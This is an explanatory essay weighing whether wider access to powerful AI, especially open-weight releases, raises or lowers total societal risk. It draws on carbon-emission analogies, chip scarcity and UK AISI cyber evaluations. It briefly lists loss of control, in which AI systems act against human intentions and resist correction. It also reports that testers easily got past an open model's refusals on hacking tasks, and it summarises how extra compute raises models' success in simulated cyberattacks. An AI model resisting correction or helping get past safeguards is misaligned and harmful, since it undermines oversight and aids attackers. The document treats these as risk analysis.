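# Does wider access to powerful AI raise or lower total risk?

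## What does it mean to widen access to AI, and which risks are being added up?

Access to artificial intelligence (AI) means being able to use an AI model for a given purpose. This requires permission or a copy of the model, as well as computing hardware, money and skill. A company with a new model can keep it in-house, offer it to selected customers, sell access to anyone with a credit card, or release it as a free download. Each option reaches more people than the one before. The model can write software and explain a diagnosis for them, but it can also help someone plan a cyberattack. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether widening access makes society as a whole safer, partly because "access" and "risk" each cover several different things.

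### Weights, training and use

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that a neural network passes data through layers of simple units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

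Running a finished model, called inference, is a much smaller job than training it. The hardware reads the weights and computes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can do this. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. A hospital might do this to improve the model's medical notes, and a criminal might do it to remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

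Recent models also give better answers with more computation per question. Two people with the same model file can therefore have quite different abilities, depending on how many chips they own.

### From a locked model to a download

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with finer steps near the open end. Put together, the levels look roughly like this:

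| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Staged or vetted access | Selected testers or customers use the model | Choose the users, watch them, end their access |
| Hosted access through an app | Anyone who signs up can put questions to the model | Filter requests, block accounts, change or withdraw the model |
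| Hosted access through code | Build the model into other software, and sometimes fine-tune it | The same, though with a poorer view of the final users |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Publish a newer version and hope people switch |
| Fully open | All of that, plus study the training code and data | The same |

A company can shut down a hosted service at any time, but once it releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies others have made. Websites that host the weights can remove them, which deters casual users. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence forbade. The paper also explains that "open source" is usually the wrong name for these releases, because most developers publish the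 weights but withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it.

Theft of a model's weights could have the same result as a release, without anyone having decided to release them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Why a download is not yet access

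In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish access to a model from its release, arguing that access also depends on resources (chips, electricity, money), technical usability, and how well the model does what the user wants, for instance in the user's language. They priced the chips needed for two large open models of early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, costing about $200,000, even in a compressed form. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed eight of the larger H200 chips, costing about $256,000. Neither figure includes the servers around the chips.

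The largest open models have since grown. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3* announcement. At four bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, while a good gaming graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes. Computing each token uses only 104 billion of the weights, which saves arithmetic, but the machine still needs fast access to all of them. Nvidia (2026) tested the model on eight of its GB300 chips, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. At the 2025 price of an H200, 64 chips would cost about $2 million, and newer chips probably cost more.

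Hardly anyone needs to buy the chips, though, because people can rent them by the hour or pay a company that already runs the model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. So in practice, most individuals would use a very large open model through a host, who could monitor its use. Mainly people who can pay for expensive hardware can use the full model unmonitored, and that cost does little to hold back a state or a rich criminal group.

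Solaiman and colleagues note that smaller versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model run on a personal computer. They also show that harm can depend heavily on a convenient interface. For example, simple apps built on image generators have let people, including minors, make fake intimate pictures of others.

### Four things that "wider access" can change

People use the phrase for at least four quantities, which can move separately.

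1. **The ability of the best model.** A laboratory can raise this while sharing nothing with anyone.
2. **The number of people who can use a given model.** Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more in late 2025. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.
3. **Total use**, meaning the amount of AI work done in a period. Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro a third below its predecessor. A price cut like that can increase use even if no new customer arrives.
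4. **The number of organisations that can build such models.** Open weights change this less than one might expect, since the recipe stays private. Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, probably changes it more. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The method needs a stronger model to copy from, so it spreads ability without advancing the frontier.

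A developer can also give up some of a model's ability in order to release it more widely. Moonshot feared hacking, so it removed cybersecurity material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights in November 2026. Metro Libre reports that the final model solved 81% of the problems on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four different goals that people call "democratisation": spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, and the power to govern it. A government could spread the profits by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen a dividend, without giving anyone else access to a model. The goals can also conflict, since a public with a real say over AI might vote to restrict its use. An argument that everyone should benefit from AI is therefore not enough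 to justify publishing model weights.

### The risks in the sum

Aggregate risk here means the expected harm to society as a whole, summed over all actors and all the ways harm could come about. The main entries are these:

- **Deliberate misuse.** Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. The worst case that people discuss is help with biological weapons.
- **Accidents.** A model invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad medical advice, and someone relies on it. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, leave less time for a person to step in.
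- **Loss of control.** AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities for this but were gaining some of them.
- **Concentration of power.** A company, a government or a small group uses AI that others lack to dominate them.
- **Slow harms of mass use.** People lose skills they no longer practise, trust machine output too readily, or lean on an AI companion in place of friends. Entry-level jobs may disappear. No single incident marks any of this.

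There is no reason to expect all five risks to move in the same direction when access widens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, based on working groups, interviews and a survey of AI laboratories and other experts, assessed six kinds of risk at different levels of access. It concluded that malicious use, failures to comply with rules and the removal of humans from decisions all increase with access. It found that the danger of a "race to the bottom" on safety grows only at the highest levels of access, while the risk of entrenching bias goes up and down. These findings are expert judgment rather than measurement. The six risks also leave out concentration of power, which wider access would most plausibly reduce, so the report cannot settle whether total risk rises or falls.

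### Expected harm, with an example

To add up such different things, risk analysts multiply the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do, and sum the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Suppose a country faces three AI-related harms in a year (the numbers are invented). Fraud is certain and costs $50 million. A major cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $1 billion, so its expected cost is $100 million. A catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost $1 trillion, so its expected cost is $1 billion. The total expected cost is $1.15 billion, and the catastrophe accounts for 87% of it, although it will almost certainly not happen that year.

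Now a developer releases a powerful model. Banks and companies use it to defend themselves, which halves both fraud losses and the chance of a major cyberattack. This cuts expected harm by $75 million. But the release also raises the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, which adds $100 million. Expected harm therefore rises by $25 million, to $1.175 billion. People would probably still call the release a success, because the catastrophe would almost certainly not happen that year and they would see less fraud and fewer attacks.

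A good record so far is therefore weak evidence about the largest term in the sum, and Özcan and colleagues make much the same point about the lack of catastrophic misuse of open models to date. Nobody can measure the difference between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1.1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If the release had instead lowered the chance by the same amount, say by helping laboratories detect a new virus sooner, the model would look excellent. A person's conclusion about access can depend on a number they have more or less guessed.

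Analysts often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each acceptable by that standard, can add up to a large increase in risk. In the example, ten releases that each added 0.1 in 1,000 would double the chance of catastrophe.

### The open letter of July 2026

The disagreement became public in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the price, and the US government was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distilling American models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24 a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026),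 posted on Microsoft's site.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed on the first day, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's two biggest rivals in closed models, signed over the following weekend. By August 3, more than 270 had signed. Anthropic, which develops Claude, was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

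The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, and that outside researchers find flaws that a single company would miss. They add that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. Much of the rest of the letter is about competition, cost and American leadership.

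Three days later, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries most about an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, and publishing weights makes no difference to that risk. His second worry is misuse and badly aligned models. He thinks open weights may well be riskier here, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. He asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

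Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. The two texts are closer than the publicity suggested, as neither side wants a ban. They mainly disagree about what to presume before the evidence is available. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Amodei wants tests before release, and since a model could presumably fail them, this would restrict some releases. That disagreement rests on a factual one about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it does, especially in biology, where he fears that an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence would take years.

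### A narrower gap and a larger total

Suppose ten companies each have a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and one of them publishes its model's weights. The capability gap between the ten companies and everyone else shrinks. A hospital's security team can now use the model to look for flaws in the hospital's systems, and so can a criminal gang. Total capability, meaning what all actors together can do with AI, also rises, because others gain capability while the ten companies keep theirs.

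If harm depended only on the total, as it does for some kinds of pollution, the release would add risk even though it narrowed the gap. But harm may instead depend on who can do what to whom, in which case the hospital's gain might or might not outweigh the gang's.

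## If the total is fixed, does it matter how capability is shared out?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, because the gas lasts for centuries and mixes through the whole atmosphere. A tonne from a banker's sports car warms the planet as much as a tonne from a farmer's tractor, though who emitted it may matter for fairness.

If the risk from AI capability depended only on the total, as it does with carbon emissions, much of the argument about access would be irrelevant. A government could set a safe total and let companies, hospitals and hobbyists divide it as they liked. The simplest test of the comparison is to hold the total fixed and change only the shares.

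### Scale, distribution and allocation

Carbon emissions are part of what ecological economists call material throughput, the flow of matter and energy that an economy takes from nature and returns as waste. In *Allocation, distribution, and scale* (1992), the economist Herman Daly separated three questions about this flow. Scale is its total size, roughly the number of people times what each uses. Distribution is how people divide it among themselves, and allocation is how they divide it among products such as cars, shoes and teapots. A society can get one right and the others wrong, so Daly wanted a separate policy for each: a collective limit for scale, taxes and welfare payments for distribution, and market prices for allocation.

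Daly's favourite example was the tradeable pollution permit. Suppose a lake can absorb 1,000 tonnes of waste a year. The authorities first create 1,000 one-tonne permits, which settles the scale. They then give the permits to citizens or firms, or auction them, which settles the distribution. The owners trade only after that. Trading changes who pollutes and who makes money, but the lake still receives 1,000 tonnes. Some environmentalists complained that such schemes favour the rich. Daly answered that this depends on who gets the permits at the start.

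Many economists would say that a separate limit is unnecessary, because making polluters pay for the damage they do will bring total pollution to the right level. Daly thought nobody could work out the right price for each extra tonne, because ecosystems can have thresholds and break down suddenly. He compared the limit to the Plimsoll line, the mark on a ship's hull that shows how deep it may safely sit. Once a ship is overloaded, moving the cargo around helps very little. But a ship whose total load is well within the limit can still be unsafe if the cargo is badly balanced.

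The damage does not have to rise in a straight line for this reasoning to work. If a lake dies suddenly at 1,200 tonnes, it dies whichever firms supplied them. In symbols, with cᵢ for the amount that actor i contributes, harm is some function H of the sum:

harm = H(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Only the sum matters, whatever the shape of H. This isn't true of poisons that stay near the chimney, because trading could concentrate all the poison in one village.

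O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply this thinking to AI. They suggest limiting the energy that data centres use, or setting "compute budgets", partly because they expect people to use machines more as the machines become more efficient. For electricity and carbon, such a cap does what Daly wanted, because a data centre's emissions do not depend on whose questions it answers. But O'Neill and colleagues also hope that their wider programme, which includes cooperatives and non-profit laboratories, will reduce the danger of catastrophe. A cap on computing would be an imprecise way to do that, because the same chips can use about the same power whether they are serving a thousand schools or running one large cyberattack.

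### Adding up harm actor by actor

Misuse of AI mostly does not flow into a common pool. Each actor does something with the capability they have, and the harm depends on what that much capability lets them do. Let r(cᵢ) be the expected harm in a year from an actor with capability cᵢ. Total risk is then:

R = r(c₁) + r(c₂) + … + r(cₙ)

Moving one unit of capability from someone who has a lot to someone who has little lowers risk by the harm the unit added in the first person's hands and raises it by the harm it adds in the second's. If r is a straight line, the two amounts cancel and sharing doesn't change total risk. If r is concave, meaning it climbs steeply at first and then flattens, the unit adds more harm in the second person's hands, so sharing raises total risk. If r is convex, meaning it starts out flat and gets steeper, the unit added more harm in the first person's hands, so sharing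 lowers total risk. This assumes that r(0) is zero, so people without AI add no AI risk.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality. On a convex curve (one that gets steeper), the value at the average of several points is never higher than the average of the values at those points. The inequality reverses on a concave curve (one that flattens out). So if a hundred people divide a fixed total, equal shares give the least possible harm when r is convex and the most when r is concave.

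Suppose there are 100 units of capability. A unit might be a rack of AI chips, since hardware is the closest thing AI has to a fixed total because the world has a limited number of chips in any one month. One person can have all 100 units, ten people can have 10 each, or a hundred people can have one each. The formulas in the table are arbitrary, except that one person holding all 100 units always causes 0.1 of harm (in billions of dollars a year, say).

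| Shape of r | Harm from one actor | One holder | Ten holders | A hundred holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.001c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Concave | 0.01√c | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Convex | 0.00001c² | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Threshold | 0.1 if c is 10 or more, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Spreading the units over a hundred people makes the harm ten times larger with the concave curve and a hundred times smaller with the convex one.

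The threshold case is unusual because risk rises and then falls as sharing widens. Going from one holder to ten multiplies the harm by ten, because each of the ten still has just enough to be dangerous. With an eleventh equal holder, everyone's share drops to about 9.1 units and the harm disappears, so extrapolating from the first ten holders would give the wrong prediction. The harm stays at zero only if the shares remain roughly equal. If one person out of the hundred gathers 10 units, the harm returns to 0.1, though the average is still one unit each.

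Matching curves to AI harms is partly guesswork. Fraud looks concave, since a swindler who writes poor English gains a lot from a modest model and probably less from upgrading to a better one. Domination of other people looks convex, because a small amount of AI doesn't give anyone much power over a country, but an enormous amount might. Help with a biological weapon probably has a threshold, because a model that gets an attacker through only four of five hard steps still leaves them without a weapon. Electricity use is close to linear.

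Society faces all of these kinds of harm at once, so the safest arrangement may be somewhere between one holder and many. Suppose a total capability of 100 is split equally, and each holder with capability c adds 0.01√c of harm through fraud and 0.0001c² through domination. A single holder causes 1.1, nearly all of it from domination. A hundred holders cause 1.01, nearly all of it from fraud. Seven or eight holders cause only about 0.41. The real numbers are unknown, and different ones would move the low point or remove it.

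The formula also uses the same curve for everyone, which works for carbon, but people differ in how much harm they would do with the same capability. Suppose 99 people out of 100 are harmless, and the last causes 0.1 of harm for every unit they hold. If each person has one unit, the total harm is 0.1. Giving all 100 units to one person chosen at random has the same expected harm, since there is a 1% chance of causing 10. But a developer who can tell people apart can reduce the harm to zero, while one who gives all the units to the harmful person causes the full 10. So who holds the capability can matter enormously, even when r is a straight line for each person and sharing evenly makes no difference in itself. This is the reason for vetting customers, which is a separate question from how many customers to have.

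### When people share income instead of tonnes

Even total pollution can depend on distribution when people share out something other than pollution, such as income. When a government redistributes income, it changes what households buy and therefore how much they emit. The effect on total emissions depends on the marginal propensity to emit, which is the extra emissions from one extra dollar of income. If this is higher for poor households than for rich ones, emissions are a concave function of income, and a more equal country with the same total income will emit more.

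Ravallion, Heil and Jalan (2000), in *Carbon Emissions and Income Inequality*, found that at a given average income, more inequality went with lower carbon dioxide emissions, both within countries and between them. They concluded that there is a trade-off between equality and protecting the climate, but that it eases as economies grow. *The Trade-off Between Income Inequality and Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (Grunewald, Klasen and colleagues, 2015) reports that the earlier study covered 42 countries from 1975 to 1992, with one average inequality figure for each country. The study pooled all the countries and years in a single regression that let the effect of inequality vary with income, population and time. This is weak evidence about what would happen if one country redistributed its income, because equal and unequal countries differ in many other ways.

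In *Income inequality and carbon consumption*, Sager (2019) got closer to the mechanism by comparing US households. The data cover 51,265 households between 1996 and 2009 and sort their spending into more than 800 categories. Sager estimated how much carbon dioxide a dollar of spending in each category caused, including emissions by suppliers abroad, and used these estimates to calculate each household's total. In 1996 the top tenth of households by income emitted about 70 tonnes each and the bottom tenth about 21 tonnes, a much narrower gap than the gap in their incomes.

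For 2009, holding family size, age, education and similar things constant, Sager's curve is roughly:

emissions = 223y − 0.258y² + a constant

Here y is after-tax income in thousands of dollars, and emissions are in kilograms. The slope is 223 − 0.516y, so an extra $1,000 is associated with about 197 kg more carbon dioxide for a household on $50,000 and about 172 kg more for one on $100,000. (Sager's text gives 210 and 197 because it omits a factor of two that the later calculations include.) Moving $1,000 from the richer household to the poorer one adds the difference, about 26 kg.

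Two American households picked at random differed in income by about $55,300 on average. Moving $1,000 from the richer to the poorer would therefore add about 28.5 kg of emissions, or 5.1% of the average emissions per $1,000 of income. Complete income equality would raise emissions by 2.3%, from 33.9 to 34.7 tonnes per household. If Americans divided their income as Swedes do, emissions would rise by 1.5%.

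These effects are small. Using a damage estimate of $31 per tonne, Sager put the climate cost of moving $1,000 at about 90 cents. Technology mattered much more. With 1996 technology, American households would have emitted 70% more in 2009 than they did.

The curve may also be somewhat inaccurate. Sager left out households with after-tax incomes above $400,000 because the survey covers the very rich poorly, so the results can't be extended to them. The method also counts a $5 organic loaf as five times as polluting as a $1 loaf, which may exaggerate richer shoppers' emissions and make the curve look straighter than it is. When Sager did not hold education and other household traits constant, the curve bent about twice as much, which would roughly double the effect of redistribution.

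Studies of more countries have not settled even the direction of the effect. Grunewald and colleagues used data on 158 countries from 1980 to 2008 and grouped countries whose emissions followed similar trends. Their results suggest that Ravallion and colleagues should not have left out lasting differences between countries. They found that more inequality went with lower emissions in low- and middle-income countries, but with higher emissions in upper-middle-income and rich countries.

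They mention several possible reasons. In a poor and unequal country, many people may have no electricity or other modern energy, so their emissions stay close to zero even if their income rises a little. Their curve is flat at the start, rather like the threshold case. In richer countries, people may copy the big cars and long-distance holidays of those just above them. Wealthy people who profit from pollution may also have enough political power to block rules against it.

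How a country becomes more equal seems to matter as well. In *The inequality-emission dilemma*, Angel, Berthe and colleagues (2026) studied 156 countries from 1995 to 2020. They found that reducing inequality before tax, which unions and minimum wages can do, raised emissions less than reducing it through taxes and government payments. Their explanation is that higher earnings give people who suffer from pollution more political influence, while a payment from the state mostly gives them more to spend. This is plausible, but a comparison of countries cannot establish it. In the earlier work they survey, the results vary with the country, the period and the measure of inequality. For the United States, they cite a study by Andersson in which more inequality went with lower emissions until 1980 and higher emissions afterwards.

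### Where the simple sum breaks down

Part of the disagreement may come from treating households as if they did not affect one another. *The Climate Cost of Inequality* (Flechtner and Middelanis, 2025) first simulated changes in income distribution within 162 countries, keeping each country's GDP fixed. Like Sager, it found that more equality raises emissions modestly. It then compared households with the same income in different countries and found that those in more unequal societies emit more. So a household's emissions seem to be related to other people's incomes as well as its own.

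In the main calculation, Sager explicitly ruled this out by assuming that each household's consumption is independent of everyone else's. In a doctoral thesis, Sager (2019) also modelled consumers who compare themselves with their peers. When people measure themselves against average consumption, their concern with status multiplies increases in spending, because one person's extra spending raises the standard for the others, who then spend more too.

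AI users also affect one another directly. A bank that uses AI to spot fraud reduces the harm a scammer can do with the same model, while a laboratory that sees a rival catching up may cut short its safety tests. The harm from actor i then depends on every actor's capability, c₁ to cₙ, so Jensen's inequality alone is not enough to determine whether sharing helps, and we need a model of how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

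Assuming a fixed total can also be misleading. Sager held total income fixed and found that equality raises emissions slightly. Economists writing on VoxEU let total income change and estimated the emissions that would come with ending poverty, using the poverty line typical of upper-middle-income countries. They found that these emissions would fall by around half if every country reduced inequality by around 17% between 2022 and 2050, because poor people would start closer to the poverty line and the economy would need to grow less to lift them over it.

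With AI, total capability can change because people can copy a model. In the example with 100 units, suppose the single holder makes copies for 99 other people, all with enough hardware to use them fully. There are now 10,000 units. All four curves give 0.1 of harm at 100 units, so if the holders do nothing to protect one another, each causes 0.1 and the total harm is 10 in every case. That includes the convex case, where dividing the original 100 units among the same hundred people would have reduced the harm to 0.001.

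## Is AI capability copied like knowledge or used up like fuel?

Everyone in that last example had enough hardware to run their copy of the model. In practice, copying a model gives people the file but not the chips needed to run it. The file can be copied freely, like a recipe, while time on the chips is closer to fuel because it gets used up.

Fuel, like other kinds of material throughput, has four properties that make its total amount worth controlling:

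1. One person's use leaves less for everyone else.
2. Amounts add up, whoever holds them.
3. Harm follows the amount.
4. Someone can cut off the supply.

If AI had all four, a limit on the total would limit the risk, and it would matter little who held the AI.

### The weights

A million people can download a model's weights without making the file any less useful to its first owner. A hospital with ten copies of a model can do no more than it could with one, unless it has the chips to run all ten at once. The number of copies doesn't determine the harm either, since a single copy in use might do more than a thousand sitting on hard drives.

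Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer cut off the supply, because it cannot recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of release decisions, counts this irreversibility as a one-time penalty for publishing. The refusals that the developer trained into the model remain after release, but they offer little protection. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, and the testers easily got past these refusals.

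### The chips

The Indian payments company Juspay does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with open models on chips it controls. It gets the model weights for free, but it can't get enough chips. Its co-founder said in November 2026 that suppliers had promised more in three to six months. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) describes other companies that have money and free cloud credits but still wait three or four months for a delivery. Other firms can't use a chip that one firm has reserved for three years.

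Rental prices also suggest that AI chips are scarce. Renting an Nvidia H200 cost 160% more in October 2026 than in January, and renting the older H100 cost 35% more (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). But there are some signs of spare capacity. In December, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

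Unlike fuel, a chip isn't used up when it runs, so people compete for time on it, and nobody can store an unused hour for later.

Chips are also much easier to count than files, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google alone held roughly a quarter, the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips. Even Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. These few owners could therefore cut off most of the world's large users.

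Restrictions on chips made computing much more expensive in China but did not stop it. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, and it requires tracking software from some Asian providers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300 chips, which sells for about $600,000 elsewhere, fetched $2.8 million in China. Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to fill the gap, and Moonshot discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more advanced chips in Europe.

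AI is hardest to control when it runs on consumer hardware. A government could conceivably switch off a data centre, but it would struggle to switch off every gaming computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though benchmarks tend to overstate how well small models perform in real use.

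### When more tries can replace a better model

How much extra compute helps depends on the task. When the work consists of many separate small tasks, doubling the number of chips can double the output, so a company can run twice as many AI conversations with customers, and a fraudster can run twice as many with victims. For a single hard task, the gain depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed.

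Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. A try fails with chance 1 − p, so k independent tries all fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ, and:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

More tries can make up for a small chance of success on each one, but they don't help if that chance is zero. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, a hundred tries give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, a thousand give about 63%, and five thousand give over 99%.

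Here, the chance that somebody succeeds is the same whether one gang tries a thousand times or a thousand people try once each. The risk from compute, like the harm from carbon emissions, therefore depends on the total and not on who contributes to it.

A better model with a p of 0.1 needs only ten tries to reach 65%, so the weaker model needs about a hundred times as many. The weaker model may still be cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a hacking run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. On a task that both models rarely solve, DeepSeek's would cost less per success if its chance of success per run were more than about a seventieth of Opus's.

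In tests of Kimi K3, more tries would probably help in one case but might not in another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reports results on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. If its true chance of success is one in ten per run, 22 runs would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

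The second test measured how far models could get in exploiting known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most serious outcome in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it in none. Kimi K3's p may be zero, in which case extra computing wouldn't help. But zero successes in 41 tries is also consistent with a p of up to about 0.07. Testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a p of 0.001 with 95% confidence. Few tests are that large, so a score of zero doesn't show that an attacker with a big budget would fail.

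### Tries that differ, and a way to recognise success

The formula applies only if the tries are independent and have the same chance of success, which is often not true in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) looked at a small Meta model that solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. By the formula, ten tries should succeed on 96% of problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the average combined problems the model usually got right with 44, out of 128, that it almost never solved however often it tried.

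Switching to another model had limited benefit, because a Google model of similar size tended to fail on the same problems. The correlation between the two models' success rates was 0.80, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

Someone also has to pick out the right answer. Suppose p is 0.001 and a checking program accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. A thousand tries will contain a right answer 63% of the time. They will also contain about ten wrong answers that pass the check. With f for the share of wrong answers accepted, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

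p / (p + f(1 − p)) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999) ≈ 9%

More tries can't raise this above 9% without a better model or a better check. Iyengar found a similar limit in practice. With enough tries, a Meta model produced a right answer to 98% of the mathematics problems, but choosing its most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time. AI judges didn't reliably fix this. On a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges.

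Repeated attempts are unusually practical in software, because a computer can check within seconds whether a program runs. Someone testing a biological procedure may have to wait days and use up materials each time. Failed attempts can also hurt a hacker, since a real company might notice the third one and block the rest. "The Last Ones" leaves out this risk, as it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

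### How results grow with the budget

AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether AI agents complete more hacking tasks when given more tokens for each one. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at 50 million, an average run cost around $10.

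When the chance of success rises with the logarithm of compute, each further gain takes more compute than the last. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, an attacker who wants to go from a 10% to a 50% chance against a hard target needs eight doublings, or 256 times the compute. The same increase spent on easy targets would allow 256 times as many attacks. A limit on total compute should therefore reduce the number of attacks more than it reduces the difficulty of the hardest attack that attackers can manage. Halving the compute would halve the number of easy attacks but lower the chance of success against the hard target by only 5 percentage points.

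The token budget also affects how long a task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measured hacking tasks by how long they take a person and estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work.

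None of the models AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten people with 30 million tokens each might each complete it, but thirty people with 10 million each would fail, although the total is the same. How compute is shared therefore matters, and compute is like carbon only when every attempt gets enough to have a chance of success.

Better models have improved AI agents' performance on multi-step cyberattacks more than bigger token budgets have. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59%. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the same network rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 with OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But AISI found that spending more tokens took no particular skill,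 so anyone with the money can do it.

Outside hacking, the effect of extra compute varies. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more inference compute than usual and many chances to resubmit an answer.

| Test | Tokens per run | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
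| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The model may lack the medical knowledge or be unable to tell when its advice is poor, though the researchers could not rule out a fault in their set-up. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

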